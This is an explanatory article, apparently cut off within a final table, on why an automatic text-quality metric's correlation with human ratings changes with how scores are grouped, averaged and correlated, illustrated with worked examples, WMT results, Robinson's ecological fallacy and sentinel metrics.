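# Why a metric's correlation with human judgement changes with aggregation, range of quality and choice of coefficient

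## How metrics are checked against human judgement

An automatic metric scores the quality of text produced by a computer system, such as a translation or a summary. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers rate a sample by hand, correlate the metric's scores with those ratings, and rely on the metric afterwards if the correlation is high. Researchers call this check meta-evaluation, and its result depends a good deal on how they set up the correlation.

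BLEU, for many years the default metric in machine translation, measures how many words and short word sequences a translation shares with a reference, which is a person's translation of the same sentence. Wei (2019), in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation*, cites results from 2018 for translation into English. BLEU's correlation with human ratings was above 0.9 when each data point was a whole translation system, with its scores averaged over the test set, and below 0.5 when each data point was a single sentence.

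The gap also occurs with metrics newer than BLEU. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) prompted OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo to rate outputs in 30 evaluation sets. On average, its ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.92 across systems and about 0.35 across the outputs of a single system. Readers need both figures to see that such a metric can be good for ranking systems but unreliable for picking out individual bad outputs.

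### The metrics and the human ratings

ROUGE, the counterpart of BLEU for summaries, measures the overlap in words between a summary and a reference summary. Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, class both as string-based metrics, which cannot handle synonyms or paraphrases. Wei gives examples from Chinese-to-English translation. One output left a man's name in Chinese characters and translated only the word "wrote". Human raters put it among the worst, but it scored 0.707 out of 1 on BLEU's sentence-level variant because it matched most of a very short reference. A sound paraphrase about the closure of two factories scored 0.066.

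A learned metric, such as COMET, is a neural network trained to predict a quality score. A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the output, a description of the quality to be rated and a rating scale, and returns a rating. Developers check judges the same way as older metrics. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini rate passages that language models had written to fill gaps in stories. Two people rated a random sample of 300 of these passages. The judge's correlation, averaged over five qualities, was 0.60 with one rater and 0.56 with the other.

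Much of the evidence on meta-evaluation comes from the metrics task, an annual competition at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT, originally a workshop). The organisers collect human ratings of the translations that research groups submitted to that year's translation contest, then compare those ratings with the competing metrics' scores.

Human scores are themselves calculated from raters' judgements, and the method has changed over the years. From 2017 the WMT organisers relied on direct assessment, in which crowd workers rate each translation on a slider up to 100. The organisers express each rating as a deviation from that worker's average, then take the mean over several workers as the human score. To find out how many workers this takes, the method's designers collected about 100 ratings for each of a few translations and looked for the point at which the mean of the first ratings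 agreed closely enough with the mean of the rest. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) describes how the task used expert translators instead from 2020. The experts mark the errors in each translation, and the score is a weighted sum of those errors. Studies of summarisation and story generation commonly use three raters and a five-point scale.

### The table of scores

Whatever the task, the data usually form a table with a row for each of $N$ systems and a column for each of $M$ inputs, where an input is one source text, document or question. Each system produces one output for each input. The cell in row $i$ and column $j$ holds the human score $z_{ij}$ and the metric score $x_{ij}$ for system $i$'s output on input $j$.

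Evaluation datasets usually have many more inputs than systems. Gao and colleagues give the usual range as a few to some dozens of systems, and tens to thousands of inputs. SummEval, a widely used set of news summaries, has 16 systems and 100 inputs. The WMT 2022 data have 13 to 15 systems and roughly 1,300 to 1,900 rated segments per language pair.

An invented table with three systems and three inputs shows the arithmetic. Each cell gives the human score (1 to 5) followed by the metric score (0 to 100).

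| System | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 / 30 | 2 / 10 | 3 / 20 | 2 / 20 |
| B | 3 / 50 | 4 / 40 | 2 / 30 | 3 / 40 |
| C | 4 / 60 | 3 / 50 | 5 / 40 | 4 / 50 |

### Four ways to group the table

A correlation coefficient is computed from a list of paired numbers, and there are four common ways to get such lists from the table. In the formulas below, $c$ stands for any correlation coefficient. The worked values use Pearson's $r$, whose formula is given later. Like the other coefficients, it ranges from −1 to 1.

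**System-level correlation.** Average each row first, then correlate the $N$ pairs of averages:

$$C_{\text{system}} = c\big((\bar{x}_i)_{i=1}^{N},\ (\bar{z}_i)_{i=1}^{N}\big), \qquad \bar{x}_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} x_{ij}, \quad \bar{z}_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} z_{ij}$$

In the example the human averages are 2, 3 and 4 and the metric averages are 20, 40 and 50, so $r$ = 0.98.

**Within-input correlation.** Correlate down each column, then average the $M$ results:

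$$C_{\text{within-input}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} c\big((x_{ij})_{i=1}^{N},\ (z_{ij})_{i=1}^{N}\big)$$

The three columns give 1.00, 0.72 and 0.65, with a mean of 0.79.

**Within-system correlation.** Correlate along each row, then average the $N$ results:

$$C_{\text{within-system}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big((x_{ij})_{j=1}^{M},\ (z_{ij})_{j=1}^{M}\big)$$

The rows for A, B and C give −0.50, 0.50 and −0.50, with a mean of −0.17.

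**Pooled correlation.** Ignore rows and columns, and correlate all $N \times M$ pairs at once:

$$C_{\text{pooled}} = c\big((x_{11}, x_{12}, \ldots, x_{NM}),\ (z_{11}, z_{12}, \ldots, z_{NM})\big)$$

The nine cells give $r$ = 0.52.

The same eighteen numbers therefore give a correlation of 0.98, 0.79, 0.52 or −0.17, depending on how they are grouped. All four figures are correct, and each grouping corresponds to a different use of the metric. System-level correlation matters for choosing between systems, as when a research group compares the BLEU score of a new system with that of an older one. Within-input correlation matters for choosing between outputs for the same input. Chhun and colleagues recommend it for judging whether a metric would work as a training signal, and some translation systems use a metric at run time to choose among candidate translations. Within-system correlation matters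 for finding the weak outputs of a system that has already been chosen. Pooled correlation matters when one scale has to serve for every system and input, for example when a developer discards all outputs below a fixed score.

A fifth grouping could average each column and correlate the averages across inputs, which gives −0.94 in the example. Gao and colleagues exclude it because it may reflect how hard the inputs are and doesn't show which system or output is better.

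### One quantity under several names

The literature has no settled names for the groupings apart from "system-level". These are the names in four of the papers:

| Term | Gao and colleagues | Deutsch and colleagues | Chhun and colleagues | Hossain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System-level | system level | system-level | system-level | system-level |
| Within-input | input level | group-by-item | story-level | sample-level |
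| Within-system | item level | group-by-system | – | – |
| Pooled | global level | no-grouping | – | – |

The most confusing term is "item", which the two papers use differently. Deutsch and colleagues use it to mean a source segment, so their "group-by-item" correlation is calculated across systems for each input. The "item level" correlation in Gao and colleagues is calculated across inputs for each system. In the example above, one of these correlations is 0.79 and the other is −0.17.

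The term "segment-level" is even less precise. In machine translation, a segment is the sentence or short passage that a system translates as one unit. Deutsch and colleagues use "segment-level" for all three groupings that work with individual translations. They report that the WMT task has mostly used the within-input version, but switched to the pooled version in 2021 and reported all three in 2022. Two "segment-level correlations" from neighbouring years may therefore not be comparable. Wei defines the term only as the correlation between the segments' metric scores and their human scores and does not specify the grouping, so it is unclear which grouping the figure of "below 0.5" for BLEU uses.

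Some papers do not report how they grouped scores to compute a correlation, and Gao and colleagues complain about this in their field. The study's design can help readers infer the grouping. A random sample of outputs, like the 300 passages that Hossain and colleagues used to check their judge, does not include every system's output for every input, so a correlation over it is closest to a pooled correlation.

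### Three coefficients

The other choice is the coefficient $c$ itself. Three are in common use. Each takes $n$ pairs of scores $(x_k, z_k)$.

Pearson's $r$ is the covariance of the two lists divided by the product of their standard deviations:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n}(x_k-\bar{x})(z_k-\bar{z})}{\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n}(x_k-\bar{x})^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n}(z_k-\bar{z})^2}}$$

Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how closely metric scores and human scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other, so it depends on the sizes of the differences between scores as well as their order.

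Spearman's $\rho$ is Pearson's $r$ applied to ranks in place of scores, where tied scores share the average of the ranks they occupy. It responds to order alone: any change to the metric's scale that keeps the order leaves $\rho$ as it was. If there are no ties, it reduces to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{k=1}^{n} d_k^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_k$ is the difference between the two ranks of case $k$. Many papers print only this short form, though it is not exact once ties occur. For the nine cells of the example, which contain several ties, the short form gives 0.59 and the full definition 0.57.

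Kendall's $\tau$ works on pairs of cases. A pair is concordant if the metric and the human raters put its two members in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. The version called $\tau_b$ adjusts for ties:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_z)(C + D + T_x)}}$$

Here $C$ and $D$ are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, $T_z$ is the number of pairs tied only in the human scores, and $T_x$ is the number tied only in the metric scores. The formula excludes pairs tied in both. $\tau_b$ depends on how many pairs the metric orders correctly, and a misordered pair lowers it by the same amount whether the scores differ by a little or a lot.

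The nine cells of the example form 36 pairs. Of these 21 are concordant and 8 discordant, 4 have a tie only in the human scores, 2 only in the metric scores, and 1 in both. That makes $\tau_b = 13/\sqrt{33 \times 31}$, or 0.41. The three coefficients differ on other parts of the table too:

| Scores from the example | $r$ | $\rho$ | $\tau_b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three system averages | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
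| Three outputs for input 2 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| All nine outputs | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Comparing two metrics requires the same coefficient for both, because a value of 0.4 on one coefficient is not necessarily worse than 0.5 on another.

Four groupings and three coefficients give twelve ways to validate a metric on one table. Gao and colleagues used all twelve on SummEval to rank 32 metrics, including BLEU, ROUGE, learned metrics and language-model judges. No two of the twelve produced the same ranking, and changing the grouping affected the rankings more than changing only the coefficient.

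## Why averaging over many outputs changes the correlation

The grouping changes the correlation so much because every score depends on the general quality of the system, the tendency of that input to get high or low scores, and whatever is peculiar to the one output. Each grouping removes some of these and keeps others. Averaging a system's scores over many inputs removes most of what is peculiar to single outputs, so a metric that correlates poorly with human judgement across single outputs can still correlate well across systems.

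### Three parts of a score

Treat the metric's score for system $i$ on input $j$ as a sum of four terms, and the human score likewise:

$$x_{ij} = \mu_x + s_i + q_j + e_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij} = \mu_z + s'_i + q'_j + e'_{ij}$$

The constants $\mu_x$ and $\mu_z$ are the overall means. The system effect $s_i$ is system $i$'s average minus the overall mean. The input effect $q_j$ is input $j$'s average minus the overall mean, and would be strongly negative for a sentence that every system translates badly. The residual $e_{ij}$ is the remainder, which includes anything specific to that output, such as a system mistranslating one idiom, and any inconsistency in the scoring. Primes mark the same terms for the human scores.

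In the invented table of three systems and three inputs, the overall human mean is 3. System A averages 2, so its system effect is −1. Input 1 averages 2.67, so its input effect is −0.33. Adding both effects to the overall mean gives a predicted human score of 1.67 for A's output on input 1. The actual score was 1, so the residual is −0.67. The metric scored the same output 30, which is the sum of an overall mean of 36.7, a system effect of −16.7, an input effect of 10 and a residual of 0.

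Let $\sigma_s^2$, $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ be the variances of the metric's system effects, input effects and residuals, with primes again for the human scores. Let $\gamma_s$, $\gamma_q$ and $\gamma_e$ be the covariances between each of these parts and the corresponding part of the human scores. To keep the algebra short, we assume that the three parts vary independently of one another and that residuals on different inputs are independent.

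### Which parts each grouping keeps

Within a single input, every system has the same input effect. Adding a constant to a list of numbers changes neither its variance nor its covariance with another list, so only the system effects and the residuals count:

$$C_{\text{within-input}} \approx \frac{\gamma_s + \gamma_e}{\sqrt{(\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2)({\sigma'_s}^2 + {\sigma'_e}^2)}}$$

Within a single system the system effect is the constant, and the input effects and residuals remain:

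$$C_{\text{within-system}} \approx \frac{\gamma_q + \gamma_e}{\sqrt{(\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2)({\sigma'_q}^2 + {\sigma'_e}^2)}}$$

Pooling keeps all three parts:

$$C_{\text{pooled}} \approx \frac{\gamma_s + \gamma_q + \gamma_e}{\sqrt{(\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2)({\sigma'_s}^2 + {\sigma'_q}^2 + {\sigma'_e}^2)}}$$

The system-level correlation needs one more step, because the averaging comes first. System $i$'s average metric score over $M$ inputs is

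$$\bar{x}_i = \mu_x + s_i + \bar{q} + \bar{e}_i$$

All the systems answer the same inputs, so the mean input effect $\bar{q}$ is the same for each of them and drops out. The system effect occurs unchanged in all $M$ scores, so averaging leaves it whole. The residuals differ from score to score and partly cancel. A sum of $M$ independent residuals has variance $M\sigma_e^2$, and dividing a quantity by $M$ divides its variance by $M^2$, so the mean residual has variance $\sigma_e^2/M$. By the same argument its covariance with the human mean residual is $\gamma_e/M$. That gives

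$$C_{\text{system}} \approx \frac{\gamma_s + \gamma_e/M}{\sqrt{(\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2/M)({\sigma'_s}^2 + {\sigma'_e}^2/M)}}$$

All four formulas are approximations, but they are accurate enough to show roughly how large the correlations are. In practice, a within-input correlation is calculated for each input over a limited number of systems, then averaged across inputs. That average need not equal the ratio of the underlying covariances and variances.

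Suppose that the metric scores and the human scores each have a variance of 0.10 from systems, 0.30 from inputs and 0.60 from residuals. Suppose also that the metric's components correlate with the human ones at 0.9 for systems, 0.2 for inputs and 0.3 for residuals. Multiplying each correlation by the corresponding variance gives the covariances $\gamma_s$ = 0.09, $\gamma_q$ = 0.06 and $\gamma_e$ = 0.18.

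| Grouping | Covariance | Variance of each score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-input | 0.09 + 0.18 | 0.10 + 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Within-system | 0.06 + 0.18 | 0.30 + 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Pooled | 0.09 + 0.06 + 0.18 | 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.60 | 0.33 |
| System-level, $M$ = 100 | 0.09 + 0.0018 | 0.10 + 0.006 | 0.87 |

The metric is the same in every row. Its scores track the quality of systems well and the quality of individual outputs poorly. The last row is the only one where averaging removes enough of the residual for system quality to dominate.

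### How the correlation rises with the number of inputs

When the metric and human scores have the same variances, as here, the system-level formula is a weighted average of two correlations, that of the system effects ($\rho_s$) and that of the residuals ($\rho_e$):

$$C_{\text{system}} \approx w\,\rho_s + (1-w)\,\rho_e, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2/M}$$

The weight $w$ is the share of the variance in system averages that comes from the systems themselves. With one input, $w$ is small, and the result is the within-input correlation. As $M$ grows, $w$ approaches 1 and the result approaches $\rho_s$.

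| Inputs ($M$) | Residual variance left | Weight $w$ | System-level correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 1000 | 0.0006 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Most of the rise comes early. The weight reaches one half when $M$ equals $\sigma_e^2/\sigma_s^2$, which is 6 inputs in this example. Going from 100 inputs to 1,000 adds only 0.03, and the correlation never exceeds 0.9, however many inputs are used. If the systems were closer together, with a variance of 0.01 between them instead of 0.10, the weight would reach one half at 60 inputs.

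*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* reaches the same law from the comparison of two systems. If $F(X_1)$ and $F(X_2)$ are the metric's scores for two systems on one input, then the average difference over $M$ inputs has variance

$$\frac{1}{M}\,\mathrm{Var}\big[F(X_1) - F(X_2)\big]$$

which, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes, is small because $M$ is usually very large. In the example, the residuals of two systems on a single input typically differ by about 1.1 (one standard deviation), while their system effects typically differ by about 0.45. One input therefore gives very little idea which system is better. Averages over 100 inputs cut the 1.1 to 0.11 and leave the 0.45 as it was.

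A system share of 10% is realistic for current benchmarks. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, split the variance of 350,000 ratings into components by system, test question, judge and their interactions. Nine language-model judges scored answers from 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations) from 0 to 5. Differences between systems made up 4.1% to 4.5% of the variance on two widely used question sets, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, and 19.2% on a third, Arena-Hard. With shares like these, most of the variance in a judge's scores comes from sources other than differences between systems, even if the judge ranks systems very well.

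The formula assumes that every system answers the same inputs. If each system had its own random sample of inputs, the input effects would no longer cancel exactly, though averaging would divide them by $M$ along with the residuals. The system-level correlation at 100 inputs would then be 0.85 instead of 0.87. With one input per system, it would equal the pooled value of 0.33.

Some metrics don't score a system by averaging its sentence scores. BLEU, for example, counts matches over a whole test set. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, checked metrics of this kind and found that their scores stabilise with more data, much as an average does.

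### Why a crude signal is enough for ranking systems

Published results show jumps similar in size to the one in the example. Chhun and colleagues compared metrics with human ratings of stories from ten systems on 96 prompts. One metric, BERTScore, compares an output with a reference using a neural language model's numerical representations of their words. Its Pearson correlation with human ratings of story complexity was 0.558 within prompts and 0.955 across systems.

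Wei's analysis of BLEU shows how a metric can be informative about systems even when it is a poor guide to the quality of single sentences. Wei sorted Chinese-to-English translations into thirds by their human scores and plotted the sentence-level BLEU scores for each third. The scores for the bad and average translations overlapped heavily. Only the good third stood out, because a translation that matches the reference almost word for word is nearly always a good one. BLEU fails to identify many good translations and can't separate average ones from bad ones, but a system that produces more good translations will also produce more near-matches, which raise its overall score.

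Suppose a metric gives 1 to a fifth of good outputs, chosen at random, and 0 to all other outputs. If half of all outputs are good, the metric's correlation with quality on single outputs is only 0.33. Suppose also that one system's outputs are good 60% of the time and another's 40%. On ten outputs each, their expected totals are 1.2 and 0.8, so the worse system will often tie or win. On 1,000 outputs each, the expected totals are 120 and 80, each with a standard deviation of about 10, so the better system will almost always score higher.

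This works only because the metric detects the same fraction of good outputs from every system. If it detected a fifth of the good outputs from the better system and two fifths from the worse one, the expected totals would be 120 and 160. Scoring more outputs would then make the wrong ranking more likely.

### Averaging also exposes bias between systems

In the variance example, this kind of unequal treatment shows up as a low or negative correlation between the two sets of system effects. Change $\rho_s$ from 0.9 to −0.2 and leave everything else alone, so that $\gamma_s$ becomes −0.02. The system-level correlation at 100 inputs is then

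$$\frac{-0.02 + 0.0018}{0.10 + 0.006} \approx -0.17$$

The within-input correlation is still positive, at $(-0.02 + 0.18)/0.70$, or 0.23. The metric has a modest tendency to score the better output higher on any one input, but when scores are averaged over 100 inputs, it tends to score the worse systems higher. The correlation changes sign at nine inputs, where the residuals' covariance, $0.18/9 = 0.02$, cancels the system effects' covariance of $-0.02$.

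Averaging could lower a metric's correlation with human judgement if the metric favours long answers. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) lists this preference among the known biases of language-model judges. Suppose the best system writes concisely and the metric gives a small bonus for length. On a single question, the bonus is small compared with the other differences between two answers. Over a test set, those differences go both ways and cancel, but the bonus remains in the average because it always goes to the wordier system.

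Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, apply a long-standing distinction from educational testing, between random and systematic error, to the scoring of generated text. Random errors balance out to zero over repeated measurements while systematic errors persist, so a larger test set reduces only random error.

Wei and Jia measured how much of each kind remains in practice. They calculated the pairwise error of several metrics, the share of system pairs that a metric orders differently from the human averages, on four years of WMT translations into English. They then resampled the data thousands of times to separate this error into the part caused by noise in the human ratings, the part caused by the limited size of the test set, and bias, which is the error that would remain with unlimited test data and noise-free human labels.

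On the translations, BLEU ordered 14.1% of the pairs wrongly, with 12.7 percentage points of that due to bias and 0.7 to the limited test set. BERTScore did better, with an error of 10.2%, of which 8.6 points came from bias. For ROUGE on the SummEval summaries, the error was 29.6%, with 29.4 points from bias. Wei and Jia conclude that metrics would gain little from more test examples at these datasets' current sizes. Their analysis takes the long-run average of the human ratings as the truth, so it counts any bias the raters share as real quality.

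Anand's components include a similar term for language-model judges, the interaction between system and judge, which is large when individual judges consistently overrate or underrate particular systems. The error it adds to a system's average falls as the number of judges grows, but doesn't depend on the number of test questions.

### The ecological fallacy

Social scientists encountered the difference between averages and individuals long before anyone scored translations by computer. In the first half of the twentieth century, sociologists studying how two traits go together in people often had figures only for areas, such as the percentage of a state's residents who couldn't read. They correlated the area figures and drew conclusions about people. In 1950, Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* used the 1930 United States census to show how wrong such conclusions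 could be.

The census covered about 97 million people aged ten and over. About 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of those born in the country, so illiteracy and foreign birth had a small positive correlation among individuals. When Robinson correlated the percentage of foreign-born residents with the percentage of illiterate residents across areas, the correlation was strongly negative. The correlation between illiteracy and being Black had the same sign at both levels but was nearly five times as large across areas as among individuals.

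| Correlation with illiteracy, 1930 | Individuals | 48 states | 9 census divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign birth | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |

The seemingly contradictory figures for foreign birth are compatible if immigrants tended to live in states where the native-born population was highly literate. The state percentages would then mostly reflect the native-born majority.

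Psychologists had made the general point even earlier. Gelman (2011), in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics*, quotes Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer, who trace the idea to a 1939 article by E. L. Thorndike and the name "ecological fallacy" to Selvin in 1958. The fallacy is to assume that a relationship between groups also holds between the individuals in them.

Robinson's paper also contains an equation that links the levels. In his setting $r$ is the correlation over all individuals, $r_w$ is the average correlation within areas, and $r_e$ is the "ecological" correlation between area averages. The quantities $\eta_X^2$ and $\eta_Y^2$ are the shares of each variable's variance that lie between areas. Rearranged slightly, the equation is

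$$r_e = \frac{r - \sqrt{1-\eta_X^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_Y^2}\;r_w}{\eta_X\,\eta_Y}$$

We can replace areas with systems and people with outputs in the equation. Then $r$ is the pooled correlation, $r_w$ is the within-system correlation, and $r_e$ is the system-level correlation for a very large number of inputs. In the variance example, a tenth of the variance lies between systems, so the equation becomes $r_e = 10r - 9r_w$. With $r$ = 0.33 and $r_w$ = 0.267, $r_e$ is 0.90, the same limit as before.

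Because of the multipliers 10 and 9, output-level correlations are a bad guide to system-level ones. When the system effects correlate at −0.2 instead of 0.9, the within-system correlation doesn't change, and the pooled correlation falls only from 0.33 to 0.22. A reader who saw only the two pooled correlations could easily think they came from metrics of similar quality, even though the system-level correlations are near 0.9 for one metric and −0.2 for the other.

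Robinson also explained that group correlations are larger in size than individual ones whenever the correlation within the groups is no larger than the correlation over everyone, which he considered the normal situation. Larger areas strengthened the effect, as his step from states to census divisions shows. He concluded that ecological correlations cannot substitute for individual ones. The two can be equal in theory, but only under conditions that real data hardly ever meet. The parallel with metrics is loose, since a researcher who adds inputs keeps the same systems rather than merging them into groups.

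A metric can have a high system-level correlation without being able to tell a good output from a bad one. It can also correlate positively with human judgement on individual outputs and still rank systems incorrectly, as in the example with biased system effects.

### Nine systems or two thousand texts

Averaging also leaves far fewer data points to correlate, a drawback that the formulas omit. Shimorina (2018), in *Human vs Automatic Metrics*, compared the two levels on WebNLG, a dataset for systems that turn database facts into sentences. She used 223 inputs, each a set of one to five facts, and the texts that nine systems generated from them. Crowd workers rated every text on a three-point scale for semantic adequacy (whether the text conveys the facts), grammaticality and fluency, with three ratings per text. The metrics were BLEU, TER (which counts the edits needed to turn an output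 into the reference) and METEOR (which also accepts synonyms and different forms of a word).

At the sentence level, all the Spearman correlations between metrics and human ratings were statistically significant. The highest was 0.73, between METEOR and semantic adequacy, and the others ranged from 0.49 to 0.59. At the system level, only the correlation between METEOR and semantic adequacy was significant. The paper gives no formula for its sentence-level correlation, which seems to be pooled over all 2,007 texts.

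Significance depends on the number of data points as well as on the size of the correlation, so this result need not contradict the usual pattern, in which systems give the higher correlations. With nine systems, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level in a two-tailed test, which allows for a correlation in either direction. Shimorina also applied a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter significance level for each test when a study makes many. For nine comparisons between metrics and human ratings, the correction would raise the threshold above 0.8. With 2,007 texts, a correlation of about 0.07 would be significant even at the 0.1% level, if the texts were treated as independent.

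A system-level correlation of 0.6 would therefore not have been significant, while a text-level correlation of 0.1 would have been. With only nine systems, the lack of significance doesn't show that the metrics were worse at ranking systems than at scoring texts. An earlier study by Reiter and Belz did find significant system-level results, but Shimorina points out that it used a one-tailed test without the correction, which is easier to pass and less robust.

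More inputs would have helped little. They would make each system's average more precise, but the correlation would still be calculated from nine points. More systems are harder to find, because someone has to build each one.

Shimorina concludes that sentence-level correlation is more relevant than system-level correlation because it better supports error analysis, which is a good reason for a developer who wants to find a system's mistakes. Reiter and Belz had an equally good reason for reporting only system-level correlations, since they believed that metrics like BLEU aren't meant to be meaningful for individual sentences.

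### Matching the level to the use

Each use of a metric calls for its own correlation, and the variance example shows how well the same metric would do in each. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, there is a simple way to see what a Pearson correlation of $r$ is worth in practice. The probability that the metric puts two randomly chosen cases in the same order as the human scores is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

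When a developer uses a metric to choose between systems, the system-level correlation should come from a study with about as many inputs as the developer's own test set. In the running example, a correlation of 0.87 at 100 inputs means that the metric and the raters agree on about 83% of system pairs. A developer who compares systems on ten inputs can expect a correlation of 0.68 and agreement on about 74% of pairs.

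These percentages apply to pairs drawn from the whole range of tested systems, and a good correlation over that range doesn't guarantee good decisions about each pair. Chhun and colleagues tested this by resampling their stories and checking, for every pair of systems, whether human ratings and metric scores led to the same conclusion about which system was better, or whether there was no clear difference. The metrics DepthScore and BaryScore did very badly on this test, despite having some of the highest system-level correlations in the study.

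**Choosing among outputs for one input.** The example's within-input correlation of 0.39 corresponds to agreement on 63% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This may be too optimistic when all the outputs come from one system. Studies compute within-input correlation across different systems, so part of it comes from the metric giving better systems higher scores. Within one system, the system effect is the same for every output, so the expected correlation is closer to that of the residuals, 0.3, which gives agreement on about 60% of pairs.

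The best metric for comparing outputs for the same prompt may not be the best for ranking systems. When Chhun and colleagues combined the rankings from three correlation coefficients, the top five metrics within prompts included chrF, which counts matching sequences of characters, and a version of ROUGE. At the system level, the top five were all based on neural language models. Only BERTScore was on both lists.

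**Flagging bad outputs of one system.** *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) reports correlations within a single retrieval-augmented generation system, in which a search step finds documents and a language model uses them to answer questions.

The within-system correlation in the example is 0.27. If a company's staff used a metric with that correlation to pick out the lowest-scoring tenth of its chatbot's answers, about one in five of the answers they read would belong to the truly worst tenth. That is double the one in ten they would find by reading answers at random, but about 80% of the worst answers would still go unread. The same metric can order more than four out of five pairs of systems correctly.

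A metric's original validation often covers only some of these uses. Oliva and colleagues tabulate the level at which designers first compared well-known metrics with human judgement. The designers of BLEU, ROUGE and the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 as a judge, made the comparison only at the system level. The designers of Prometheus, a language model trained to grade answers against a scoring guide, tested it only on individual outputs. Someone who wants to use AlpacaEval to pick out weak answers, or Prometheus to rank systems, needs evidence beyond those first studies.

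## What a pooled correlation mixes together

A pooled correlation mixes differences between inputs, between systems, and among outputs for the same input. A metric that ignores the outputs can therefore still do well if it gives lower scores on hard inputs, because most systems get low human scores on those.

### Three invented metrics

Suppose systems A, B and C translate three sentences, of which the first is hard and the third is easy. On every sentence, the human raters score C one point above B, and B one point above A. Each cell gives the scores of A, B and C in that order. Human scores range from 1 to 5 and metric scores from 0 to 100.

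| | Human | Difficulty metric | Reversed metric | Ranking metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 (hard) | 1, 2, 3 | 20, 20, 20 | 30, 20, 10 | 30, 40, 50 |
| Sentence 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 40, 40, 40 | 50, 40, 30 | 30, 40, 50 |
| Sentence 3 (easy) | 3, 4, 5 | 60, 60, 60 | 70, 60, 50 | 30, 40, 50 |
| Within-input $r$ | | 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Within-system $r$ | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Pooled $r$ | | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.71 |

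(Pearson's $r$ is undefined when all the scores in a list are the same. The table counts these cases as 0.)

The difficulty metric and the ranking metric have identical pooled correlations, even though the difficulty metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, which makes it useless for choosing among them, and the ranking metric puts the translations of every sentence in the right order. The reversed metric gives the worst translation of every sentence the highest score and would also rank the three systems backwards, but its pooled correlation is still positive. In the numerator of its $r$, the differences between sentences contribute +120 and the differences within sentences contribute −60, for a total of +60.

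A relationship that holds within every group can vanish or reverse when the groups are combined, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. A similar reversal occurred in the 2023 WMT metrics task. For Chinese-to-English translation, *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) reports that a metric called eBLEU had an average within-input correlation of 0.22 but a pooled correlation of −0.08.

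A metric can gain more from difficulty alone when human scores vary more between inputs. If a metric gives all outputs for an input the same score, its pooled correlation can't exceed the square root of the share of human variance between inputs. In the earlier variance example, that share was 30%, which allows a correlation of up to 0.55. The metric in that example reached only 0.33, even though it carried some information about the outputs.

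### The sentinel metrics

Perrella and colleagues built metrics of this kind, which they called sentinel metrics, to test the WMT rankings. Each one predicts the human score of a translation from incomplete information. The source-only sentinel uses only the sentence to be translated, and the reference-only sentinel uses only the human reference translation, so neither uses the translation it scores. The translation-only sentinel uses the system's translation without the source or the reference, so it can assess fluency and grammar but not whether the meaning is right.

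All three use XLM-RoBERTa large, a multilingual language model that converts a text into a list of numbers, and a small neural network that turns those numbers into a score. The researchers trained them on WMT data from 2017 to 2022 to minimise the squared difference between the predicted and human scores. For each sentinel, they made one pass through the direct assessments from 2017 to 2020, then one pass through the expert error annotations.

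The researchers then added the sentinels to the 32 metrics of the 2023 task and recomputed the rankings. The table shows some of the Pearson correlations for Chinese to English, with ranks in brackets. Metrics share a rank if the difference between them isn't statistically significant, so the pooled and within-system correlations have only 24 ranks each and the within-input correlation has 14.

| Metric | Pooled | Within-input | Within-system |
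|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 0.650 (1) | 0.421 (2) | 0.610 (1) |
| MetricX-23 | 0.625 (2) | 0.373 (3) | 0.580 (2) |
| Translation-only sentinel | 0.580 (3) | 0.201 (11) | 0.578 (2) |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.540 (4) | 0.000 (14) | 0.561 (3) |
| Reference-only sentinel | 0.506 (5) | 0.000 (14) | 0.525 (4) |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.449 (7) | 0.434 (1) | 0.378 (9) |
| COMET | 0.396 (9) | 0.364 (4) | 0.345 (12) |
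| BLEU | 0.119 (19) | 0.208 (11) | 0.093 (20) |
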